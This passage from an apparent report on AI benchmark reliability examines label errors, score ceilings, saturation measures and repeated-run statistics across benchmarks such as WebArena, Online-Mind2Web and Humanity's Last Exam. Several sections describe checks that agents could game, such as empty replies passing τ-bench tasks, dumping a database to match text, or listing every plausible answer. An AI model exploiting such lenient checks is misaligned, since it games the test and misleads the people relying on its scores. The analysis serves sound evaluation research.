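The last column is the score divided by the ceiling. At 40 percent, wrong labels lower the agent's score by about two points, and nearly all its failures are its own mistakes. At 90 percent, the agent fails only about 5 percent of the sound tasks, but its score implies a failure rate of 10 percent. A developer who studied its 30 failures would spend half the time on tasks the agent could never have passed. If the agent improved from 90 to 95 percent, its failures would seem to have halved, although it would now pass every sound task.

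Some wrong labels pass agents that failed the task. For example, a test that checks only whether the agent reached the right page passes agents that did nothing useful there. Such errors raise the scores of weak agents but don't affect a faultless agent, so the highest possible score stays the same.

A score can also be above the estimated ceiling. If 15 of the 300 tasks have wrong labels, an agent that passes 291 tasks, or 97 percent, must have passed at least six of the faulty ones. The agent may have learned the wrong answers, for example from the model's training data, or the judge may be passing answers that don't match the label. The estimate of 15 may also be too high, so a high score can help to show that a benchmark is sound. Human graders passed Hark's Handoff on 293 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks, so if they were right, at most seven tasks were impossible at the time.

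Near the top, wrong labels on a few tasks can reverse the order of two agents, unless every agent fails the same faulty tasks. Suppose 15 of a benchmark's 300 tasks have wrong labels. An agent that completes all 285 sound tasks and fails the faulty ones scores 95 percent. A worse agent that completes 280 sound tasks and happens to match eight wrong labels scores 96 percent. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, errors in the tests are larger than the gaps between neighbouring top agents.

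### Errors in well-known test sets

An error rate of 5 percent is realistic. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used collections of images, text and audio for wrong labels. A trained model flagged items where it confidently predicted a different label, then crowdworkers reviewed the flagged items and confirmed about half of them as errors. The error rate averaged 3.3 percent and ranged from 0.15 percent for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10 percent for QuickDraw (doodles). These are minimum rates because nobody reviewed the items that the model hadn't flagged.

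The same researchers found that large image models reproduced the labels' systematic errors more often than small ones did. This supports the idea that a model can score above the ceiling by learning a benchmark's mistakes. It also means that correcting the labels can favour the smaller model.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models that covers 57 subjects, has more errors than most of those collections. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) had experts check 100 questions from each subject. They published these 5,700 questions as MMLU-Redux and estimated that 6.49 percent of all MMLU questions contain an error. Some have the wrong answer marked as correct, some have several correct answers or none, and others are too unclear to answer. The errors are very unevenly distributed, with 57 percent of the checked virology questions containing one.

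A faultless model that failed every flawed question would score about 93.5 percent on MMLU. The real maximum is probably somewhat higher, since a model can still pick the expected answer to a badly written question. But *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models already scored over 90 percent by January 2025, so they had little room left to improve.

The clearest example of label errors hiding a difference between models comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 1,319 test questions. For *GSM8K-Platinum* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues ran a range of leading models on the test and examined the 219 questions that at least one model got wrong. They confirmed the original answers to 99, corrected the answers to 10, and removed 110, mostly because the wording was ambiguous.

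On the original test, Meta's Llama 405B and Anthropic's newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking each made 45 errors and scored 96.6 percent. On the revised test of 1,209 questions, Llama made 17 errors and Claude made two, so nearly all of Claude's apparent errors came from problems with the original test. With so few errors left, a difference of 15 between the models is far too large to be luck.

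The flawed questions accounted for about 43 of Claude's errors but only about 28 of Llama's. Llama tied with Claude because it matched the original answers on about 15 more of these questions, which should not have counted. It may have seen those answers in training, or it may have read the ambiguous questions the same way their writers did.

The team reviewed only questions that some model had failed, so the review would have missed any wrong label that every model reproduced. This is a bigger problem for mistakes that have spread through the training data than for ambiguous wording, on which models are likely to disagree.

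### Valid tasks and valid checks

Web agent benchmarks can have problems beyond a wrong answer key, because the agent works in an environment that can break and its result may be a changed database or a placed order. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 17 agent benchmarks and drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which requires both task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the right capability. Outcome validity means that the final check shows whether the agent succeeded.

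A task can meet one requirement without the other. Asking an agent to find a walking time on a map may be a valid task, but the outcome is invalid if the check accepts the wrong number of minutes. If the website is down, the task is invalid even if the check is correct.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their outcome checks, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. On τ-bench, one of the ten, empty responses passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. An agent that output the entire database passed 40 percent of the airline tasks and 9.6 percent of the retail tasks, because some checks only look for a certain piece of text anywhere in the response.

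These flaws let an agent with no skill score higher without lowering the maximum score, so a GPT-4o agent's 35 percent on the airline tasks is less impressive than it looks.

In the browser section of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, errors lowered scores instead. Changes to websites after the benchmark's release broke 13 of the section's 46 tasks, partly because the checks looked for particular elements in a page's code. Until those tasks were repaired, a faultless agent could score only about 72 percent on the section.

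The checklist revealed lenient scoring in WebArena. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and a model judge accepted an empty reply to them as correct. Other checks searched for the reference answer inside a longer reply and ignored everything else, so an agent could pass by listing every plausible answer. The judge also made plain mistakes. One task was to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes, but the judge passed an agent that answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53.

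Zhu and colleagues estimate that such flaws inflate WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percent. They criticise the benchmark for not validating its judge, but in their detailed assessment they credit it with doing so. The mistake about the airport is real whether or not the judge was validated.

### How wrong labels change an estimate

The checklist also asks developers to calculate how much wrong labels could affect their scores. Zhu and colleagues demonstrate this on BIRD, a benchmark in which agents translate questions into database queries. In a sample of 500 tasks, 11.65 percent of the reference queries were wrong. They use this rate to adjust the leading agent's score from 74.9 percent to an interval of 66.8 to 71.4 percent.

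The adjustment goes in a surprising direction, because wrong reference queries should usually make a good agent's score too low. The formula behind it is:

estimated true rate = error rate + (1 − 2 × error rate) × score

This assumes that wrong labels are as common among an agent's passes as among its failures. But a correct query usually fails when the reference query is wrong, so wrong labels are more common among the failures. If the agent never matched a wrong reference query, it solved 74.9 of every 88.35 correctly labeled tasks, or 85 percent. The lower estimate would be correct only if the agent matched wrong reference queries as often as right ones, which could happen if it had learned the annotators' habits.

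A human SQL expert scored 92.96 percent on BIRD, above the 88.35 percent ceiling that the error rate implies. The expert may have made some of the same mistakes as the people who wrote the reference queries, or worked on a part of the benchmark with fewer errors. The true ceiling may also be higher than the sample suggests.

Although the adjustment is questionable, the resulting intervals show that rankings can be unreliable. After accounting for label errors and chance, the agent listed first on BIRD could rank anywhere from 1st to 13th.

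### Audits of WebArena

The software company ServiceNow has re-audited all 812 WebArena tasks, as El hattami and colleagues describe in a 2025 workshop paper, *WebArena Verified*. They clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected reference answers and replaced the text-matching checks. The new version reduced false failures by about 11 percent for the one agent they used as a baseline.

In the new version, the agent must report in a fixed format what kind of operation it performed, whether it succeeded and what data it found. A program then compares this report and the browser's network requests with the label. It treats "Jan" and "January" as the same month, so a difference in style no longer causes a failure. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation also describes a false pass that the new checks prevent. In this example, an agent asked to retrieve some data only opens the page that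 contains it, and the original check passed the attempt because it tested only which page the agent had reached.

The repaired benchmark still has practical problems. *Web$hell* (2026), which presents an interface for web agents, reports scores on only 789 of the 812 tasks because the other 23 depend on a copy of Wikipedia that its team could not download. Counting those 23 as failures would have capped every agent's score at 97.2 percent. The benchmark's paper also describes a "hard" subset of 137 tasks, but the subset in ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026) package has 258, so scores on the hard subset are comparable only if they come from the same version.

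*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on false fails. WebArena-Lite consists of 165 WebArena tasks that other researchers had already checked for quality. The audit tested GPT-5.5 with a memory aid in four settings, using a limit of either 15 or 25 steps, each with and without written guidance on how to do the tasks. People then reviewed every attempt that the automatic checks had failed. They changed a verdict only if the screenshots or the website's state showed that the agent had met the requirements.

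| Setting | Automatic checks | After human review | Successes the checks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 29.7% | 35.2% | 9 of 58 |
| 15 steps with guidance | 29.7% | 37.0% | 12 of 61 |
| 25 steps | 26.1% | 34.5% | 14 of 57 |
| 25 steps with guidance | 30.9% | 38.2% | 12 of 63 |

Common causes of wrong labels were correct answers in the wrong format and changes to a website that the checks didn't detect. In other cases, the agent achieved the right result but ended the attempt with an action the checks didn't accept.

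WebArena-Lite's checks rejected between 16 and 25 percent of GPT-5.5's successful attempts. If they rejected the same share of a faultless agent's attempts, that agent would score only about 75 to 84 percent. This estimate is rough, because the tasks GPT-5.5 completed may not be typical and another agent might format its answers better. But it suggests that the highest score an agent could expect without being tuned to the checks is well below 100 percent.

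Label errors also matter at low scores if they are common enough. In the automatic checks, the score of the agent without guidance fell from 29.7 to 26.1 percent when it was given ten more steps. After the review, the two results differed by a single task.

Nobody reviewed the attempts that had passed, so the corrected scores can only be higher than the originals, and Gan and colleagues found only errors that made the checks too strict. Zhu and colleagues had looked mainly for errors that made checks too lenient. The strict errors probably lower scores more than the lenient ones raise them, at least for agents trying to complete the tasks, because fixed rules also gave every agent too low a score on the WebArena tasks that Lù and colleagues had experts label. An agent that deliberately exploited the lenient checks would get a different result.

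### Is 78 percent WebArena's ceiling?

Yuan and colleagues report that people completed 78.24 percent of the WebArena tasks they attempted, compared with 14.41 percent for a GPT-4 agent. Some researchers have treated the human score as a limit. *WebATLAS* (2025), which describes an agent with a memory of past attempts, cites the score as evidence that many of the tasks "cannot be performed".

The human score on WebArena doesn't show how many of its tasks are possible. Five computer science students attempted a sample of 170 tasks and completed 133. The WebArena paper attributes about half of the 37 failures to misreading the request (such as giving a distance when the task asked for a travel time), giving an incomplete answer or leaving a form partly filled in. A more careful person could have avoided these mistakes, so if the tasks involved were all sound, at least 89 percent of the sample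 was possible. The students went further off course in the other failures, but those tasks may also have been possible.

With 170 tasks, the human score has a margin of error of about six points. It also comes from one group of students, who were probably used to software but had no special reason to know a shop's administration pages. Their score is a useful comparison for an agent, but a faultless agent could score higher.

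WebArena also deliberately includes some impossible requests. An agent passes these tasks by saying that they can't be done, so they don't lower the highest achievable score as a broken task would.

A better way to estimate the highest achievable score is to count the tasks that at least one person or agent has completed, then check the rest by hand. The completed tasks give a minimum for that score if they were graded correctly, and the manual check shows how many of the others are faulty. An average human score doesn't show the highest achievable score, because two people who each complete 78 percent of the tasks may fail different ones.

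The best WebArena score on Steel.dev's leaderboard is 74.3 percent, for an agent called WebTactix that runs on DeepSeek v3.2. That score excludes 13 tasks without a verdict. WebTactix completed 594 of the other 799, which is 73.2 percent of all 812 tasks. This is close to the human score, but most of the 205 failures could still be due to the agent's own mistakes rather than wrong labels. To tell whether WebTactix is close to the ceiling, a reader would need to know how many of those 205 tasks were sound.

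### Humanity's Last Exam

The same uncertainty now affects Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that was meant to stay difficult. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 2,500 academic questions in dozens of subjects, contributed by experts around the world. In early 2025, the best model scored 8 percent in tests by Phan and colleagues. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

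The developers probably increased the share of wrong labels by rejecting questions that leading models could answer. They did this to make the exam hard, but a model can disagree with the expected answer either because the question is hard or because the answer is wrong.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the exam keeps only the questions that models fail. Models correctly answer 80 percent of the other 950, which leaves 190. Their answers don't match any of the 50 wrong ones, so those questions stay in too. The finished exam has 240 questions, and 21 percent of its answers are wrong, up from 5 percent of the submissions.

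Expert reviewers can catch such errors, and each question went through two rounds of review. But the developers told reviewers they didn't have to fully verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes, and few questions at the limit of an expert's knowledge can be checked that quickly.

For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts, several language models and an internal team check all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided. Many of the revisions affected only the written explanation that comes with an answer, which doesn't count towards a score, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answers.

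One faulty question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the target accepts a proposal when both are the same model. The original answer was "less than always," because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The revised answer is "always," as the theory predicts. An expert could defend the original answer as a description of real hardware, but it should not have been the only one accepted. A chemistry question had no solution because its molecular masses were wrong, and a physics answer gave a negative value for an energy that must be positive.

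*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions more closely and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Other physics questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to a question about metal fatigue depends on the maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that used it would be marked wrong.

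When Zhai and colleagues tested seven models on the text questions, the revisions raised their scores by 8 to 12 points. GPT-5.2 went from 33.4 to 43.3 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro from 40.4 to 48.2. On the questions with a changed problem or answer, GPT-5.2 went from 14 to 52 percent. Its overall increase of 10 points is about a quarter of its 38-point increase on the changed questions, so the changed questions must make up about a quarter of the text questions.

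The revisions changed the scores a lot, but no model overtook another. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max, which had tied at 30 percent, ended up less than a point apart. At scores of 20 to 40 percent, even a benchmark with this many flaws was enough to separate most of the models.

The flaws matter much more at a score of 74 percent. Some correct answers to the changed questions matched the old labels. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, got 20 percent of these questions right before the revisions and 50 percent afterwards. If a faultless model matched the old labels on about a third of the changed questions, it would lose about 17 points to the errors, and the original exam's ceiling would be about 83 percent. Any errors among the 689 undecided questions would lower that ceiling further.

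Claude Fable 5.2 was marked wrong on about 26 percent of the exam. If Anthropic used the original questions, errors in the benchmark may account for around two thirds of those failures. This estimate assumes that the revised answers are right. The reviewers used answers from language models as supporting evidence, which could have biased some corrections towards answers that models tend to give. Zhai and most of the team work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-Max, but that model gained no more from the corrections than most of its rivals.

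The questions have also been public since early 2025, so models may have learned some of the expected answers, including wrong ones. Phan and colleagues kept a private set of questions to detect this. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally difficult private ones, it has probably learned some of the public answers.

The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent on it in an independent test by Artificial Analysis, which leaves 320 failures. If 5 percent of the refined labels were still wrong, they would account for at most 50 of these failures, or 16 percent, so most would still be the model's errors.

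## How can one tell that a benchmark is saturated?

Whether a benchmark counts as saturated depends on the definition. Researchers have used at least three: the best systems match people, they score close to the highest possible score, or their scores no longer show which of them is better. The last two can disagree, because a benchmark can still separate good agents from better ones when scores are near the ceiling, or stop separating them long before any agent gets there.

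### Three definitions

Human-level performance is the least useful definition of saturation, though the easiest to explain. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rejects it because human scores are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because a benchmark can still distinguish between systems that all outperform people. Human scores for web benchmarks are patchy too. OpenAI listed none for WebVoyager, and WebArena's comes from only five students.

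Most people call a benchmark solved when scores are roughly at the ceiling, which has to be estimated because it depends on how many tasks are impossible or have wrong labels. Scores near the ceiling can still be informative if the benchmark is large enough. The difference between agents that score 98 and 99 percent is 100 tasks on a benchmark of 10,000, far more than chance would normally produce, but only one task on a benchmark of 100.

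The definition based on separation fits the main reason for running a benchmark, which is to find out which system is better. But a benchmark on which the five best agents all score 30 percent would also count as saturated under this definition alone, even though it is far from solved.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if its best systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are also approaching the ceiling. If the best systems are indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again without anyone changing it, because a new kind of model may score clearly higher than the others. In conference slides on the same study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example.

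### Sampling error

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the tasks someone could have written. Another 300 errands on similar websites would have produced a slightly different success rate for the same agent. The standard error gives the typical size of this chance variation:

standard error = √(success rate × (1 − success rate) ÷ number of tasks)

The standard error of a 90 percent success rate on 300 tasks is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300), or 1.7 percentage points. The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 3.4 points either way. When two agents are compared, both scores have this error, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large. Two agents near 90 percent must therefore be almost 5 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

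| Number of tasks | Margin on a score of 90% | Difference needed between two agents near 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 points | 8.3 points |
| 300 (Online-Mind2Web) | 3.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 643 (WebVoyager) | 2.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 2,500 (Humanity's Last Exam) | 1.2 points | 1.7 points |

Quadrupling the number of tasks only halves the margin of error. A benchmark would need almost 7,000 tasks to detect a one-point difference between two agents that score near 90 percent.

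The score difference needed to distinguish two agents statistically shrinks as scores approach 100 percent, but so does the room for improvement. On 300 tasks, two agents near 97 percent must differ by about 2.7 points, and an agent at 97 percent can gain only three more.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the loss of separation into a number between 0 and 1. They take the best and the fifth-best score on a benchmark, s₁ and s₅, and compare the gap between them with a standard error:

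standard error of the difference = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ standard error of the difference

index = exp(−R²)

If the five best systems have identical scores, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high if the index is at least 0.9, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

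This formula for the standard error uses the square root of n, the number of tasks, where the ordinary formula uses n. The benchmarks studied range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and under the ordinary formula a few very large ones would look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. The square root reduces this effect, but it treats a 300-task benchmark as if it had only about 17 tasks, which makes the standard error four times too large.

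Using the square root of n can make a benchmark look more saturated than it is. If the best agent scores 93 percent on 300 tasks and the fifth scores 87, the index is 0.70, or high saturation, although sampling error would rarely produce a six-point gap between two equal agents. Using n itself can make a benchmark look less saturated than it is. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the five best models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent, and the index is 0.92. With the full 500 it would be 0.14, or low saturation, even though the gap is only five problems and well within sampling error. The cut-offs between the levels make sense only when the index uses the square root.

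The formula also leaves out the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead, so the leading system always counts as being at the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated test of language models, has an index of 0.99, but its best models score only about 79 percent. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation, which a reader could not tell from the index alone.

### The index on Online-Mind2Web

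The five highest scores a reader might find for Online-Mind2Web are 97.67 percent for Hark's Handoff, 97.3 for Navigator n1.5, 97 for Browser Use Cloud, 93 for GPT-5.4, and 90.53 for an agent that combines Claude Opus 4.6 with the Agent Browser Protocol tool. Steel.dev lists the last three. This list leaves out Blink's reported 100 percent, which is not on the official leaderboard.

The gap between first and fifth place is 7.14 points. The effective size is √300, or 17.3, so the standard error of the difference is √((0.0228 + 0.0857) ÷ 17.3), or 7.9 points. Dividing the gap by the standard error gives an R of 0.90. The index is therefore exp(−0.90²), or 0.44, which is moderate saturation. The table shows how other reasonable choices would change this result.

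| Choice | Scores compared | Index | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 97.67 and 90.53 | 0.44 | Moderate |
| Full 300 tasks instead of the square root | 97.67 and 90.53 | Below 0.000001 | Very low |
| Number of tasks ignored | 97.67 and 90.53 | 0.95 | Very high |
| Third-best score instead of fifth | 97.67 and 97 | 0.99 | Very high |
| Official leaderboard only | 97.67 and 57.3 | Below 0.0001 | Very low |

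The index cannot settle whether a benchmark is saturated, because it can put the same benchmark at either end of the scale. Akhtar and colleagues found similar instability when they varied the settings for all their benchmarks. Using the full number of items left only 18.3 percent of the benchmarks at the same level, and comparing the top three systems instead of five left 48.3 percent. The order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, so the index is better suited to comparing many benchmarks than to judging one.

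The official leaderboard's result is misleading for a different reason. Careerflow displays only five agents, with scores of 97.67, 97.3, 78.7, 69.0 and 57.3 percent. Two of the five are versions of Navigator, and the older one dates from November 2025, a month after the Gemini agent in fourth place. The wide gap shows how few developers have paid for human grading since then, not that the benchmark can separate the best agents of late 2026.

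The five scores in the main calculation also came from different judges. People graded the first two, Browser Use applied its own model judge, and OpenAI used a different judge that relied on screenshots, according to Steel.dev. Human graders and WebJudge differed by 14 points on an earlier version of Navigator, twice the gap between first and fifth place here. If a single judge had graded all five agents, their scores might have been nearly equal or well separated.

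### What predicts saturation?

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which they found in the reports that major developers publish with their models. They excluded benchmarks that use images, so most tests of web agents fell outside the study. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of the 60, and very high on 14 of those. The exact count would change with the settings, but the leading models' scores had clearly bunched together on many commonly used benchmarks.

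Age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. The difference was not statistically significant on its own, but age remained one of the strongest predictors in a regression that included the other properties. Developers have had more time to tune their systems to older benchmarks, and test items have had more time to leak into training data, but the study could not establish which of these causes mattered.

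The finding that a benchmark's size predicts its index follows partly from the formula, which includes the number of items. Suppose the best system scores 91.5 percent and the fifth 88.5. The index is 0.95 with 100 items and 0.61 with 10,000, although the scores are the same. Larger tests do separate systems better, so the finding is correct, but it isn't independent evidence.

A study of 60 benchmarks found no sign that private test sets prevent saturation, and its slides present the idea that they do as a busted myth. That is too strong, because only four of the benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share of private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7 to 93 percent. A sample this small would probably not show whether private questions offer a lot of protection or none.

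The effects of other apparent causes mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for age. English-only benchmarks were more often saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Frequently cited benchmarks followed the same pattern. Benchmarks written by experts seemed less likely to be saturated than others of similar age. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were saturated no less often than multiple-choice ones.

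### Pass or fail

In a November 2026 study of agent benchmarks, Dong, Zhan and Hu argue that much of the saturation problem lies in the scoring. Most of these benchmarks score each attempt only as a pass or a fail, so an agent that barely passes gets the same credit as one that does far better. The usual response to saturation is instead to write harder tasks.

Their clearest example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests with numerical scores. They grouped agents that the benchmark cannot tell apart into tiers. The contest scores separated the ten best models into three tiers. They then rescored the same attempts as passes or fails, with the median human contestant's score as the pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and all ten fell into one tier. Nearly half of all the attempts had beaten the median human, and the pass/fail scores did not record by how much.

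A single pass mark separates systems only if their ability is near it. Raising the mark to the contest winner's score split the ten best newer models into two tiers, but 89 percent of the older models then scored zero on every contest.

Dong, Zhan and Hu propose a graded score instead. For a quantity J where more is better, such as the speed of a program, it is:

score = log(J ÷ baseline) ÷ log(reference ÷ baseline)

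An attempt scores 0 if it fails a basic validity check or does no better than the baseline. The maximum is 3, so that no single task can dominate the average. If an expert made a program four times as fast as the baseline, an agent that makes it twice as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes it eight times as fast as the baseline scores 1.5. On ALE-Bench, this score restored the three tiers.

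They also tested the idea on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands. In 18 of its 89 tasks, the test measures a quantity such as running time, compares it with a threshold and discards the measurement. They reran 13 of these tasks and kept the measurements. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tied on passes and fails. On a task about speeding up a financial calculation, all three passed every time, but Claude typically achieved a 10.9-fold speedup, while the other two achieved a 1.3-fold speedup, which only matched the reference solution. With three attempts per task, the evidence for differences on particular tasks is stronger than the evidence for an overall ranking.

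Graded scores don't always help. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail scoring already separated the leading models, and graded scoring blurred the differences because some competition results were so extreme. Many tasks also have no suitable quantity to grade. Dong, Zhan and Hu found no such quantity in any of 30 sampled tasks from the desktop benchmark OSWorld-Verified. Most web errands are probably similar, since details such as the address on a Pad Thai order are either right or wrong.

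They recommend reporting cost, which every agent has, separately from success. On Princeton's HAL leaderboard, the two best runs on Online-Mind2Web, both with models from 2025, completed 42.3 and 40.0 percent of the tasks, which is a statistical tie, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577. According to HAL, a bookkeeping error has doubled some of its listed costs, but even if the larger figure is halved, that run cost more than four times as much as the other.

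The record of a successful attempt may also reveal something about a model's ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity benchmarks. The researchers classed an item as saturated if the three most capable models of the previous six months had all solved it. They had a model judge compare pairs of correct solutions to such items, and used the results to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder items. The predictions had about a fifth of the squared error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores.

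That baseline was easy to beat, because it assigned every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. The method also failed when a new kind of model appeared, underestimating the first reasoning models of early 2025. In mathematics and science, it did no better than the baseline in four of ten periods. Still, web agents leave long trajectories, so evaluators can compare how two agents completed an existing task without writing a new one.

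### Hard tasks and broken tasks

To distinguish saturation from stagnation, one has to examine the tasks that every agent fails. If the best agents are stuck at 80 percent, they still have plenty of room to improve if the remaining tasks are sound, but the benchmark is saturated if those tasks are broken.

Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, carried out this kind of examination on the development records of Terminal-Bench 3. The records cover 639 tasks with scores, including many that the maintainers later rejected. No agent had legitimately completed 125 of them. The researchers put each of these through a series of checks:

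1. Does the author's own solution pass the test?
2. Did technical faults cause fewer than half of the agents' failures?
3. Is the task free of known tricks that pass the test without doing the work?
4. Do the records include at least one run of the author's solution, with no failed runs?

Of the 125 tasks, 78 passed all four checks. The author's solution failed on 14, technical faults dominated on 8, and 4 could be passed only by a trick. The records held too little evidence to decide on the other 21.

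Two tasks with a success rate of zero show why the score alone is uninformative. Agents failed the first in all 33 attempts, typically writing about 275,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, while the author's solution passed. These failures give some evidence about what agents cannot do. All 18 attempts at the second task ended in a technical failure before the agent had done any substantial work, so they give no such evidence.

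Even the 78 surviving tasks may not be genuinely difficult. For 53 of them, the task author's solution had run only once, and a solution that passes once might fail the next time. A pass also doesn't prove that the test would accept a different correct solution. A finished benchmark should have a smaller share of faulty tasks than these records, because reviewers try to remove them. But reviewers can't identify faulty tasks from the success rate alone. Agents passed 17 percent of attempts on tasks that reviewers rejected as ambiguous and 18 percent on those rejected as broken or unpredictable, and a sound but difficult task could easily have a similar rate.

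Lue Chee Lip and colleagues looked at the shortest successful attempt at each task that at least one agent had completed. On tasks that agents rarely completed, that attempt typically took about 24,800 tokens, twice as many as on the easier ones. The length of an attempt is therefore a partial indicator of difficulty, though it also depends on how wordy a model is.

### Comparing agents task by task

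Agents tested on the same benchmark attempt the same tasks, but comparing them by sampling error treats them as if they had attempted different ones. McNemar's test instead compares their results task by task. It counts the tasks that only the first agent completed (b) and those that only the second completed (c), ignoring tasks on which both succeeded or both failed, and calculates (b − c)² ÷ (b + c). If the agents were equally good, a result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

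Suppose two agents complete 270 and 282 of 300 tasks, or 90 and 94 percent. An ordinary comparison of the two rates cannot distinguish them. But if the better agent completed 15 tasks that the other failed, and failed only 3 that the other completed, McNemar's statistic is 12² ÷ 18, or 8, which is strong evidence of a difference. If the agents had no failures in common, the counts would be 30 and 18, and the statistic would be only 3. The success rates are the same in both cases, so a reader needs each agent's result on every task to tell the cases apart. The OSU NLP Group has released these results for the agents it tested in 2025.

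This approach gives a more direct check on Online-Mind2Web than the index does. Handoff failed seven of the 300 tasks. With so few failures, an exact version of the test is more reliable than the formula. Under the exact test, a new agent would have to complete at least 299 tasks to be distinguishable from Handoff, because a lead of 298 to 293 could be due to chance. If a few of the tasks are impossible, no agent could demonstrate that it is better than Handoff. Online-Mind2Web therefore meets both conditions for saturation for the strongest agents, though it still separates weaker agents well.

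The item-level definition in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* leads to a similar conclusion. Of the 300 tasks, Handoff failed about seven, Navigator n1.5 about eight and Browser Use Cloud about nine. Together they failed at most about 24 different tasks, and all three completed the rest. Only the tasks that at least one of them failed can show a difference between them, and only if the three sets of graders applied the same standard.

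HAL publishes a chart of which agents completed which tasks, and treats the share of tasks that at least one agent completed as a sign of how saturated the benchmark is. That share helps estimate the ceiling, but it is a poor measure of saturation because it rises with the number of attempts. If 22 agents, the number of runs on HAL's page, each had an independent 10 percent chance of completing any given task, that share would be about 90 percent.

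### Running the agents more than once

An agent's score can also change when it repeats the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified under each of 12 sets of conditions. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation persisted when they set the models to always choose the most likely next word. If a developer runs an agent once and reports an improvement of two or three points, the improvement may be due entirely to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and calculating in advance how many runs are needed to detect the expected improvement.

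Repeated runs can also distinguish between agents with equal scores. Suppose two agents each complete about 90 percent of tasks in a single run. The first completes the same tasks every time, so it completes 90 percent of them eight times in a row. The second has an independent 90 percent chance on every task in every run, so on average it completes only 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent, of the tasks eight times in a row.

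Pass^k is the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. Researchers can estimate pass^k by running each task more than k times. If an agent succeeds in c of m runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the m runs. With nine successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 36 ÷ 45, or 80 percent. The benchmark's pass^k is the average over all its tasks.

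Real agents fall between the two extremes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5 percent of the tasks on an average run and 47.5 percent of them on all 20 runs. If it had had an independent 66.5 percent chance of completing each task on each run, it would have completed almost none of them all 20 times. Its successes were instead concentrated on tasks that it completed nearly every time.

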